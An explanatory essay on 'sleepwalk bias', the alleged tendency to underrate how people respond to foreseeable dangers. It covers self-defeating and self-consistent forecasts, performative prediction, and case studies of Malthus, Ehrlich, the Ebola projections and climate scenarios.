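# Sleepwalk bias and the charge that catastrophe forecasts ignore how people respond

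## What sleepwalk bias is and where the idea came from

Sleepwalk bias is the alleged tendency to overestimate how often people will fail to act against a danger they can see coming. A forecaster with the bias projects a growing threat forward but leaves out much of what governments, firms and ordinary people would do to stop it, so the forecast is too pessimistic. The idea comes from debates about existential risks, meaning threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future.

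Schubert (2016) introduced the term "sleepwalk bias" in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a short post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, forecasting and the dangers of artificial intelligence. He complained that "too often we postulate that people will sleepwalk into a disaster". For example, Karl Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing that would avert a bloody revolution. Later writers forecast environmental ruin and the exhaustion of natural resources, and in the 1990s many people expected computers to fail in 2000 because of the Y2K bug, a fault in the way software stored dates. Schubert holds that in most or all of these cases a catastrophe could have happened, and that determined and ingenious people prevented it.

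That is a claim about what would have happened without the response, and it has two parts. The danger must have been real, and the response must have prevented the catastrophe. If the danger was never real, the forecaster made a different mistake, because he overrated the threat but may have judged the response well. Schubert asserts both parts for his examples but doesn't argue for either.

### Predictions and warnings

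One of the two causes Schubert gives for the bias is that extending a trend takes less mental effort than working out how people will react to it and change it. His post opens with a link to an earlier LessWrong post, *The Argument from Crisis and Pessimism Bias*, which describes a habit that contributes to the same error. Campaigners like to argue that crime, poverty or inequality has got worse and that society must therefore act. The argument persuades people because they mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and because they expect whatever trend they hear about to continue. Many campaigners then convince themselves of a decline that has not happened. The evidence for this is thin. In the comments on the earlier post, its author agreed that it would be nice to see proper empirical work on whether people have a pessimism bias at all.

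The other cause is confusion between predictions and warnings. A prediction is what the forecaster expects to happen, all things considered, including how people will respond. A warning is a statement of what will happen unless someone acts.

Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes will fail this winter. As a warning, this means the brakes will fail unless she replaces them. As a prediction, it means the mechanic expects them to fail even though she now knows about the problem and can pay to fix it. The probabilities of the two can be very different. Suppose brakes this worn fail in 80 of 100 cars if nobody replaces them, and 95 of 100 drivers replace them once warned. Five cars stay unrepaired, and four of those fail. The mechanic can therefore truthfully warn of an 80% chance of failure but should predict about 4%. Someone who reads the 80% as a prediction has confused the two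 kinds of statement. Someone who predicts 40% because they assume half of all drivers will ignore the warning has underestimated how people respond, which is sleepwalk bias in its pure form.

Schubert thinks that in practice people slide between predicting and warning, so their "prediction-warnings" look too pessimistic when read as bets. He also considers a less innocent possibility, that some forecasters mean their pessimism as a prediction and that this works better than a warning. Someone who hears that disaster will follow if nobody acts can assume that somebody will. They can't reassure themselves this way if the forecast gives disaster a high probability even after counting all the expected effort. If the forecast frightens people into doing more than the forecaster allowed for, it fails because people heard it, which makes it a self-defeating prediction. Schubert suggests that this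 may be why people predict disasters when they could have warned of them.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later essay that borrows his term, applies the idea to climate scientists and claims that they sound more alarmed in the popular press than in their papers. A forecast that included the policies they expect governments to adopt would be more accurate, but it might reduce the worry that drives those policies. The essay doesn't measure this difference in tone, so it is best read as a plausible account of the motive.

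All this makes it harder to show that any particular person is biased. A writer whose warning readers mistake for a prediction has made no error, and a campaigner who exaggerates on purpose may privately hold quite accurate beliefs. The people with the bias are those who really expect others not to act, and who are wrong about this too often. Any of the three could write "this will end in disaster", and a critic usually has to guess which kind of person wrote it.

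### When people do sleepwalk

Schubert never claimed that people always wake up in time. On 24 April 2016, prompted by the comments under his post, he added a list of conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen at all, or the people who would have to act cannot observe it well. His examples are the financial crisis and "possibly AGI", artificial general intelligence, which means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.
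- People can observe the danger in some sense, but it does not stand out enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns. Here he names climate change.
- Conflict gets in the way, as it did before the First World War, or free-riding does. Climate change appears again under this heading, since each country gains from other countries' emission cuts and would rather leave the cost to them.
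- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

Speed, poor visibility and low salience affect whether people notice the danger in time, while conflict, free-riding and technical difficulty affect whether they can do anything about it. This distinction also matters for the definition, because sleepwalk bias concerns dangers that people can see coming. A forecaster who expects no response to something that nobody can yet observe may be right.

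Schubert also guesses that forecasters do not separate these situations enough. In his words, "predicted sleepwalking has less variance than actual sleepwalking". Suppose, to use invented figures, that people would fail to act against an easy danger 10% of the time and against a hard one 80% of the time. A forecaster who assumes 60% for both is fifty points too pessimistic about the easy danger and twenty points too optimistic about the hard one. His average of 60% is above the true average of 45%, so he does have sleepwalk bias. But correcting for it by subtracting fifteen points from every forecast would make his forecast for the hard danger worse.

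So even if the bias is common, nobody can correct a forecast for it without first asking what sort of danger the forecast concerns. Schubert similarly concludes that people should model the likely amount of sleepwalking separately for each existential risk. He presents the point about variance as a guess, without data.

### Adams's law and the weaker claim

A commenter under the post thought the idea resembled the "Law of Slow-Moving Disasters" proposed by Scott Adams, the creator of the comic strip *Dilbert*. Adams claimed that humanity finds a way to avoid any slow-moving disaster it can see coming. His examples included Thomas Malthus's predictions of famine, global nuclear war, the end of oil and the American national debt.

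Other commenters found the list weak. One pointed out that Malthus had said food would run out *if* population grew without limit, which it did not have to do and has not done. Adams had counted a warning as a failed prediction. Another commenter doubted that several nuclear close calls, followed by the surprising and peaceful collapse of the Soviet Union, counted as foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. Another noted that the American deficit might be shrinking while the debt kept growing, and asked how many of these looming disasters had ever been real.

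Adams's law had come up on LessWrong a couple of years earlier in *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big”*, whose writer had interviewed Adams by phone. Adams's wording there was that "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed". Commenters replied with disasters that people had not fixed in time, including tobacco, overfishing, pre-industrial deforestation and the African slave trade. A defender of the law questioned what "in time" could mean, asking whether the world had failed to fix Hitler because he killed millions, or had fixed him because he did not get to kill the many more he intended to. The defender also argued that smoking deaths were falling in the United States and that the rise in poorer countries was a separate, more recent problem.

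His opponent answered with a minimum test, which was that a problem has not been fixed if it is still getting worse. Smoking failed this test, because doctors had known for at least six decades that it kills and the number of smokers in the world was still rising. The test is crude, but it makes it possible to prove the law wrong, which the original wording hardly does. Adams could explain away any counterexample if he had enough freedom to decide where a disaster begins and ends and how much advance notice counts as plenty.

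Adams treats slowness as time to prepare, but other writers see it as a reason people fail to act. A report on slow threats from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argues that such problems seldom move people to action even when they get attention, because human brains did not evolve to respond to large, gradual dangers. *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy* (Olson and Rejeski, 2018) contrasts acid rain and ozone depletion, which emerged fairly rapidly, with the larger class of environmental problems in which small, hardly noticeable changes add up over time. Schubert's conditions leave room for both views, since people may fail to respond to a danger either because it comes too fast or because they hardly notice it.

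Schubert answered the comparison by distinguishing his claim from Adams's. Adams's law is an all-things-considered claim about how things will turn out, while sleepwalk bias is a pro tanto consideration, a reason that other reasons can outweigh. He allowed that stronger considerations on the other side might exist, in which case people would be too optimistic about existential risk overall, despite sleepwalk bias. He did not list any, but one candidate is that people tend to judge how bad a hazard can get by the worst they have seen, and no one has seen human extinction.

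The weaker claim is much harder to refute than Adams's, because a single unprevented disaster does not disprove it. One commenter tried to refute it with his own list: the First World War, which broke out after more than a month of crisis in which diplomats might have settled matters; Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union; the half-empty lifeboats of the *Titanic*; and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert asked in reply whether these were meant as cases of sleepwalking or of wrong forecasts. The distinction is sound, because a disaster that people failed to prevent counts against sleepwalk bias only if forecasters had expected them to prevent it. If the forecasters had expected failure, they were right, and the case is not evidence of bias in either direction. Testing the claim therefore requires both the forecast and the outcome in each case.

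Schubert's post gives only a few examples. A commenter observed that the proper method would be to gather a representative sample of predictions and warnings and see how they turned out, but that this is hard. He could think of disasters that were averted, as Schubert had, but also of some that came despite warnings, such as climate change. Schubert claims that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. That is a claim about averages, so examples that come to mind cannot settle it.

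### What the claim does to an estimate of AI risk

Schubert applied the argument to people who study existential risk. If the bias is common, he wrote, it would not be surprising if they had it too, which would be a reason to worry somewhat less. He added that they have thought a lot about the matter and may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it.

He also thought that, even if forecasts of existential catastrophe are too pessimistic, it would be dangerous to let that reduce the effort spent on prevention, given the stakes and how few people worked on the problem in 2016. Optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too, because if people hear that society will surely deal with a threat, some who would have worked on it may do something else. For example, Adams said in his interview that he expected the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses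 human intelligence, to turn out all right because of his law. The reviewer commented that, if so, humanity would owe much to the loud early warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and his associates, which would mean that Adams's optimism depended on other people's worry.

The dispute matters for AI because any estimate of the chance of catastrophe assumes something about whether society will correct course, even if the forecaster never states it. Two forecasters could agree entirely about the technology and both put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if governments and companies carry on as they are, and at 10% if they mount a serious response. If one thinks a serious response is 90% likely, their overall estimate is 14%. If the other thinks it is 20% likely, theirs is 42%, three times as high, only because they disagree about how likely a serious response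 is.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* attributes at least part of the wide spread in estimates of AI risk to this kind of hidden premise, and recommends that forecasters publish conditional predictions, one for each kind of social response. These would show readers where two forecasters differ, but not how likely a serious response is. AI is a difficult case on that question, because it is the only future technology Schubert lists among the dangers that people might really fail to see in time.

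## How a warning changes the outcome it predicts

A forecast about something people control can change what they do, and so change whether it comes true. The sociologist Robert Merton illustrated this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it isn't. Depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their money, the lengthening queues alarm other depositors, and the bank fails within two days. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

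A warning normally defeats itself, the reverse of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" but mentioned it only in a footnote, which referred readers to his 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action. Sociologists have written little about it since. Biggs (2011) noted this neglect in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a handbook chapter, but also left the subject out for lack of space.

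Biggs splits a self-fulfilling prophecy into steps. Someone believes a claim, acts because of the belief, and the action makes the claim true. A warning that people heed follows the same steps, except that the action makes the predicted outcome less likely. Suppose engineers publish a probability that an old dam above a town will fail within ten years. Some residents hear of the forecast, and some of those believe it and press the council for repairs. The council repairs part of the dam, which makes it less likely to fail. This process can fail at any step, because residents may never see the forecast, may suspect the engineers of exaggerating the risk to get work, may lack the money, or may pay for repairs that don't hold.

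A warning can make a bank more likely to fail and a dam less likely to, because depositors protect themselves by withdrawing money, which harms the bank, while residents protect themselves by strengthening the dam.

### The response function and the self-consistent forecast

The response function *g* takes the published probability of the disaster, *f*, and gives its probability once people have reacted, *p* = *g*(*f*). It summarizes every step from publication to repair.

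Suppose the dam has a 60% chance of failing if nobody touches it, and a complete repair would remove 80% of that risk. Suppose also that the town does a share of the repair equal to the forecast, so that a forecast of 50% gets half the work done. Then *g*(*f*) = 0.6(1 − 0.8*f*), which gives these results:

| Published forecast | Risk after the town reacts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 41% | 41% |
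| 60% | 31% |
| 100% | 12% |

If the engineers publish the no-response figure of 60%, the town does 60% of the repair and the risk falls to 31%. If they publish a reassuring 10%, the town does little of the repair and the risk stays at 55%. The first forecast is 29 points too high and the second is 45 points too low.

The engineers might try to allow for the reaction by publishing 31% from the start. But a forecast of 31% frightens the town less than one of 60%, so the town does less in response and the risk ends up at 45%. Each further correction changes the town's response, and so changes the risk again. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

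The solution is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Such a self-consistent forecast satisfies *f* = *g*(*f*). For the dam, this means *f* = 0.6 − 0.48*f*, so 1.48*f* = 0.6 and *f* is about 0.41. If the engineers publish 41%, the town does 41% of the repair and the risk is 41%.

In 1954 two papers proved that, under fairly general conditions, a forecast can remain accurate after people respond to it. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers plan according to the price they expect, and Herbert Simon studied election polls that influence voters. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, and assumed that the response function is bounded and continuous, meaning that it has no jumps.

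For a single probability, the proof needs only a graph of *g*(*f*) − *f*, the gap between the risk that follows a forecast and the forecast itself. At a forecast of 0% the gap can't be negative, because no risk is below 0%, and at a forecast of 100% it can't be positive, because no risk is above 100%. If *g* has no jumps, the gap must be zero at some forecast, and that forecast is self-consistent. For the dam, the gap falls from 0.6 to −0.88 and crosses zero once. A response function that slopes downward always gives exactly one crossing, while one that slopes upward, as in a bank run, can give several. Brouwer's theorem extends the argument to many interdependent numbers.

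### What the forecaster has to know

The proof guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that this takes a great deal of information. The forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, because the correct forecast depends on the level of belief. Public forecasters may therefore never learn the right number.

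If the dam's engineers publish 41% but the town reacts only half as strongly as they assumed, the risk ends up at 50%. If instead the engineers assume half the true reaction, they publish 48%, the self-consistent forecast for a town that reacts that weakly. The real town does more than they expected, and the risk falls to 37%. This second mistake is exactly sleepwalk bias. The engineers can make it even if they know everything about the dam and allow for the effect of their own forecast, because they have the wrong response function for the town.

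Palacio-Vera proposes a partial solution, a model with two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid the road they think everyone else will take. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after every error. If the group has enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it, as long as the forecaster could have made a correct forecast in private. But people can learn from errors in this way only when the situation repeats, and they don't face the same catastrophe repeatedly.

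The distinction also matters for forecasts that society will sleepwalk into catastrophe. A hermit would help repair the dam only if he thought too few others would turn out, so an announcement that nobody will act gives him a reason to help. The same announcement keeps a tracker at home. A pessimistic forecast about other people's inaction can therefore prevent that inaction or help cause it, depending on who hears it.

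A correct public prediction is also less certain to exist than the 1954 papers suggest. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

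### When no forecast can be right

Governments often act only when a number reaches a threshold. Suppose the town council can release money for a thorough repair of the dam only if the engineers put the risk at 30% or more. Then the risk is 60% after any forecast below 30%, and 5% after any forecast of 30% or above. A forecast of 29% is too low by 31 points, and a forecast of 30% is too high by 25. No number the engineers can publish will be correct, because the response function drops from 60% to 5% at the threshold and never equals the forecast.

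A reader made the same distinction in a comment under *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*. The essay treats self-defeating predictions as a paradox, and the commenter replied that a stable prediction usually exists for continuous quantities, by the argument from the graph. He allowed exceptions for forecasts that have to name a single outcome, such as the winner of an election, and for cases like a friend who sets out to spoil your prediction of your own half-marathon time. He thought such cases were quite unlike predicting degrees of warming. That seems right for the climate itself, but less so for political reactions, which can jump in response to a declared emergency or a legal trigger.

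### Forecasting again and again

Computer scientists met the same problem when they trained models on data that the models had influenced. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In one of their examples, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

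The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. For a single probability scored by squared error, this is the same as a self-consistent forecast. They show that repeated retraining converges to one stable point if *ε* is smaller than *γ*/*β*. Here *ε* measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, and *γ* and *β* describe the shape of the loss function, the formula that scores errors. For squared error *γ* and *β* are equal, so retraining converges if a one-point change in the forecast always moves the risk by less than one point.

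Suppose there are many similar dams above many similar towns, and for each new group of dams the engineers publish the failure rate that followed their last forecast as the new forecast. With the original response function, raising the forecast by one point lowers the risk by 0.48 points, so the condition holds. After a first forecast of 60%, the next five are 31%, 45%, 38%, 42% and 40%, approaching 41%. Each forecast misses the resulting failure rate by 0.48 times as much as the one before.

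Now suppose the towns react more strongly, and each extra point of forecast removes 1.2 points of risk until none is left. A self-consistent forecast still exists, at about 27%. But if the engineers first publish 60%, the towns repair so much that the risk drops to zero. The engineers then publish 0%, nobody repairs anything, and the risk returns to 60%. The forecasts alternate between 60% and 0% forever. Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases like this to prove that retraining can fail whenever one of their conditions doesn't hold.

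Later researchers have slowed the retraining to prevent large jumps between rounds, according to the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026). A simple version is to move the forecast only halfway to the latest figure each time. This solves the problem in the example, where the forecasts then go from 60% to 30% to 27% and stay there.

Slower updating can't help where no self-consistent forecast exists, as with the council's 30% rule. Perdomo proved in his later paper that a randomised forecast can still be accurate on average in such cases, however abruptly people react. The engineers would publish just under 30% for five dams in every eleven, chosen at random, and exactly 30% for the other six. Five towns in eleven would then face a risk of 60% and six a risk of 5%, which averages 30%. Dams with a forecast of about 30% would therefore fail about 30% of the time, provided 29.9% and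 30% are treated as the same forecast.

This is a strange way to run a warning service, and Perdomo stresses that accurate forecasts of this kind can be undesirable. If the engineers published 30% for every dam, they would be wrong by 25 points each time, but only 5% of the dams would fail. Their squared error would also be lower, at 0.11 against 0.21, because rare failures are easier to predict. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, had already found that methods that search for a stable point can converge on the worst forecast by this measure. Perdomo notes that designers of a forecasting system can choose an objective that rewards good outcomes directly, which is surely the more sensible aim for a warning.

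His method also depends on repetition. The forecaster publishes, watches what happens and adjusts, and the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. That suits loans and school grades, but someone forecasting a unique disaster has to work out the response function correctly beforehand, by reasoning alone.

### Conditional forecasts

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* proposes conditional forecasts as the remedy. The engineers could announce that the dam has a 60% chance of failing if the town does nothing, 36% if it does half the repair and 12% if it does all of it. The town's reaction changes which of these figures applies but doesn't make any of them false. The council can also see from them how much each level of repair would reduce the risk, which it can't see from a single figure of 41%.

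A conditional forecast can't be checked if its condition is as vague as "if governments respond seriously", since the forecaster can always decide afterwards whether the response was serious. Even when the conditions are precise, only one of them comes about. If the town repairs the dam, nobody can observe whether 60% was the right figure for leaving it alone, and the outcome for a single dam gives little evidence about the figure for repairing it. Estimating the overall risk also requires the likelihood of each response, which publishing the conditional figures can change, so the problem of finding a self-consistent forecast returns.

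"The probability of failure if the town repairs the dam" can mean either the chance of failure if any given town carried out repairs, or how often dams fail in the towns that choose to repair them. These can differ greatly because towns tend to repair the dams that look worst. Suppose there are 100 bad dams and 100 sound ones. Bad dams fail 80% of the time without repair and 60% with it, and sound dams fail 10% of the time without repair and 5% with it. Towns repair 90 of the bad dams and 10 of the sound ones. About 55 of the 100 repaired dams will then fail, against 17 of the 100 unrepaired ones, although repair makes every dam safer. A forecaster who reported these rates as conditional forecasts would make repair look dangerous. A forecast of catastrophe "if governments impose strict rules" could mislead in the same way if governments mainly impose such rules when the danger is already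 great.

### Judging a warning by what happened

Suppose engineers announce a 60% risk of failure for each of 100 dams, and 31 fail. This record fits three explanations. The engineers may have overstated the danger by a factor of two, as a critic could charge, so that only 31 dams would have failed even if the towns had done nothing. They may have been right about the danger and meant 60% as the risk if the towns did nothing, in which case their warnings persuaded the towns to act and saved 29 dams. Or they may have meant 60% as a prediction of what would actually happen, because they expected the towns to ignore them. Only the third explanation involves sleepwalk bias, so the number of failures alone can't show whether the engineers had it.

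The engineers could reduce failures further by announcing 100% for every dam, which would leave a risk of 12%. This gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate on purpose, as Schubert suggests some do. But exaggeration backfires if the towns find out. If they then react half as strongly to whatever the engineers publish, the next honest warning of 60% leaves a risk of 46% instead of 31%. A warning that doesn't come true can therefore be good or bad, depending on whether it honestly stated the risk if no one responded, which the outcome doesn't reveal either.

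Merton observed that the prophet of a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the beginning. When people heed a warning and this averts the disaster, a critic can cite the course of events as proof that the warning was wrong. Both overlook the forecast's effect on the outcome.

To settle such a case, someone has to establish what would have happened if people had believed something else. Biggs explains that this is hard for self-fulfilling prophecies. Experimenters can sometimes change beliefs, as when doctors give one group of patients an inert injection that the patients think is a painkiller and leave another group untreated. Where experiments are impossible, researchers look for indirect evidence. Economic historians, for example, test whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks could have predicted its failure, and suspect a self-fulfilling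 panic only if those factors could not have predicted it.

An investigator of the dams could do something similar by comparing towns that received the forecast with towns where it got lost in the post. That method fails for a danger the whole world shares, because there is no unwarned world to compare with ours. The investigator then has to work out from the physics, biology or engineering of the danger how large the risk would be if nobody responded, and find out from the forecaster's words whether he expected people to act.

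## Forecasts that left out the response

Well-known forecasts of famine from population growth, Ebola cases in West Africa in 2014, and greenhouse gas emissions in this century all held some part of human behaviour fixed. For each, there is a record of what the forecasters assumed and what people then did. The forecasters' own words also show whether they meant to predict or to warn.

### Malthus and Ehrlich on famine

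Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, as the American population had done, while the food supply can at best grow by a fixed amount in that time. He calculated that at these rates, population would grow 512-fold in 225 years and food only tenfold.

Malthus did allow for how people respond. He didn't expect population to outgrow the food supply, since people can't live without food, and he wanted to know what holds it down. He found two kinds of check. Positive checks, such as hunger, disease and war, raise the death rate. Preventive checks lower the birth rate, mainly because people who doubt they could support a family marry late or not at all. In the second edition, in 1803, he gave more weight to "moral restraint", by which he meant postponing marriage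 and staying chaste in the meantime.

Malthus's 225 years ended in 2023. By then world population had grown about eightfold, to eight billion, and food production had grown somewhat more, since people on average eat better than they did in 1798. That is not far from the tenfold increase in food he allowed for, so his food estimate was less wrong than its reputation. His larger mistake was about births. His theory included a response to rising living standards, but he got its direction wrong. He thought that better-off workers would have more children until their living standards fell again, but in the countries that became rich, families eventually had fewer.

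Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever crash programmes anyone started. Because he claimed that no response could prevent these deaths, this was a prediction rather than a warning. It was wrong by a wide margin. Famines in the 1970s, including those in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed a few million people by most estimates.

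The response that Ehrlich discounted had already begun. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, had developed short, disease-resistant wheat that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. India and Pakistan imported the seed in the mid-1960s, and farmers planted it with more fertiliser and irrigation. Between 1965 and 1970, India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 to 20 million tonnes and Pakistan's from under 5 to over 7 million. Ehrlich's book can't have caused this start to the Green Revolution, so his forecast wasn't self-defeating, although the widespread fear of hunger that he shared had helped bring in funding for the research.

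Whether this counts as sleepwalk bias is debatable. Ehrlich assumed that nothing governments tried would work in time, not that they would ignore hunger, so he underrated plant breeders and farmers more than he underrated anyone's willingness to act. He didn't accept that he had been too gloomy, and in 2009 he and his wife Anne wrote that the book's most serious flaw was that it had been much too optimistic.

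### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that scarcity largely corrects itself, because a scarce resource rises in price and the higher price prompts people to find new deposits, use less or switch to something else. In 1980 he bet Ehrlich that raw materials would not become more expensive over the next ten years. Ehrlich chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with advice from the scientists John Harte and John Holdren. They took a notional $1,000 worth of the metals, and the loser was to pay the change in its value after inflation. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

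Many writers have treated Ehrlich's cheque as proof that human ingenuity overcomes scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, tested this by rerunning the bet from every possible starting year. Ehrlich would have won in 61.2% of the 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007, with an average gain of 10.5%. Over 25-year periods he would have won 59% of the time. The decade from 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst for him. One reason is that the price of tin crashed after the international cartel propping it up collapsed in 1985, which had little to do with ingenuity.

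The 61.2% is weaker evidence than it looks. The periods overlap, so a single price boom can produce ten Ehrlich wins in a row, and the data cover only about ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier count in which Simon won five of the century's ten decades by large margins and would also have won a single bet over the whole century. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* reports that Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data likewise found in 2024 that the winner changes from decade to decade.

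The result also depends on whether prices are adjusted for inflation or compared with wages. If a metal's price keeps up with inflation while wages rise faster, its real price stays the same but a worker can buy it with fewer hours of work. *Luck or Insight?*, published by HumanProgress, an advocacy site that promotes optimism about progress, covers 110 ten-year periods up to 2019 with two changes to the method and favours Simon.

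How much people have to eat is a better test of Ehrlich's original forecast than the price of tungsten. In 2021, the economic researchers Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak looked at the measures Ehrlich had proposed for a second bet, which Simon refused. They found that calories per person had risen and indicators of malnutrition had improved, according to *Truth Serum*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It. So Ehrlich was wrong about food whichever decade is used to test his forecast.

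### Ebola in West Africa

By the end of August 2014, health workers in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 3,685 cases of Ebola, a viral disease that spreads through contact with the body fluids of the sick and the dead. On 26 September the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a projection for Liberia and Sierra Leone, the two worst-hit countries. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected that, without further interventions or changes in how communities behaved, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases.

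To correct for underreporting, Meltzer and colleagues used their model to calculate how many hospital beds Ebola patients would have filled on 28 August if the reported cases were the only ones. Experts' estimates of the beds actually in use were 2.5 times as high, so they multiplied the projected cases by 2.5. They acknowledged that the method might not account for patients whom full treatment units had turned away, and that the factor could change over time. By January 2015 the CDC had cut it to 1.5 for Liberia and 2 for Sierra Leone.

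The final count of roughly 28,600 covers only reported cases, so the fair comparison is with the projected 550,000, not the 1.4 million that critics often use. The 550,000 was still about 19 times the final count, even though that count also includes Guinea and every case after January.

A moderate change in behaviour could make so large a difference because patients infect far fewer people when they are in a treatment unit or at home with precautions. In the CDC model, a patient at home without isolation infects 0.3 people a day for six days, or 1.8 in all. A patient in a treatment unit infects about 0.12 people, and one at home with precautions about 0.18. In the scenario for Liberia, 10% of patients started out in treatment units and 8% at home with precautions, so the average patient infected about 1.5 others and the epidemic grew. Meltzer and colleagues showed that the epidemic would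 end if 70% of patients were in one of the two safer settings, which lowers the average to about 0.65. On these figures, growth stops once about half of patients are in a safer setting.

The effect of small errors in the growth rate also compounds over time. Over the 112 days from 30 September to 20 January, cases that double every 20 days multiply by about 49, while cases that double every 15 days multiply by about 177. Meltzer and colleagues suggested limiting such projections to about three months, but the January figure went nearly five months past their last data.

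CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the original projection with the cases reported by 27 December 2014:

| Country | Projected cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The projection was 28 times too high for Liberia and too low for Sierra Leone, where the epidemic kept growing through the autumn and overwhelmed treatment centres. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* (Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues, 2015) describes how cases there declined in many areas in December, when additional beds became available. Much of the same relief effort was under way in both countries, so a forecaster who had assumed that people would respond in time would have been right about Liberia and wrong about Sierra Leone.

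Researchers later estimated how many cases several parts of the response had prevented. Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra treatment beds prevented about 57,000 cases in Sierra Leone by early February of that year. Burials had also spread the disease, because mourners traditionally washed and touched the body. Tiffany and colleagues (2017) estimated that Red Cross teams prevented between 1,400 and 10,500 further cases by burying the dead safely. Both figures come from models of what would have happened otherwise, and the wide second range shows how uncertain such estimates are.

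Foreign aid explains less of what happened in Liberia. Cases there peaked at about 600 a week in mid-September, according to CDC data, before the agency published its projection and before most of the promised foreign treatment centres had opened. *The New York Times* reported in April 2015 that nine of the eleven centres built by the American military had never had an Ebola patient. Liberian health workers, local campaigns and frightened families who stopped touching the sick and the dead must have caused much of the early decline. Meltzer and colleagues had listed spontaneous change of this kind first among the reasons their projection might fail. The projection itself can't have caused the turn in Liberia, because cases peaked before it was published.

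The CDC called its estimates, including the 1.4 million, "a warning and a call to action" (Medical News Today, 2014). In its announcement, reproduced by Infection Control Today (2014), the agency stressed that the estimates used data from August and left out the American relief effort. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as that effort took hold. They also published forecasts that depended on when the expansion of treatment beds began. If it began on 23 September, daily cases would peak at about 1,300. With a one-month delay they would peak at about 4,200, and with a two-month delay they would reach about 10,200 by late January.

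Some readers mistook 1.4 million for the number of cases the CDC expected, but none of this shows sleepwalk bias in the forecasters. The same confusion returned with COVID-19.

### Climate and "business as usual"

To project future warming, climate scientists need assumptions about emissions for the rest of the century. One standard pathway was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre that greenhouse gases would cause by 2100. It assumed no climate policy and a great expansion of coal. The 2011 paper describing it was titled *RCP 8.5: A scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions*, but many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of carrying on as before.

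In a 2020 *Nature* article, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked scientists to present the emissions pathway RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case. They pointed out that it required a fivefold increase in coal use, more than some estimates of recoverable coal. It led to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, whereas they thought existing policies pointed to about 3°C.

Mann (2020) objected to this in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, contrasting Hausfather and Peters's 3°C with the range of 3 to 5°C that people usually cited from earlier UN projections. Other scientists defended RCP8.5 because it matched total carbon dioxide emissions up to that point. Hausfather and Peters replied that two lower pathways matched recent emissions much better by the same method. A few years of data can't settle the matter, because pathways that end far apart in 2100 start out close together.

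In April 2026 the scientists who design the pathways dropped the old high-end one when they published new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling (Van Vuuren et al., 2026). They judged its high emissions implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026). President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

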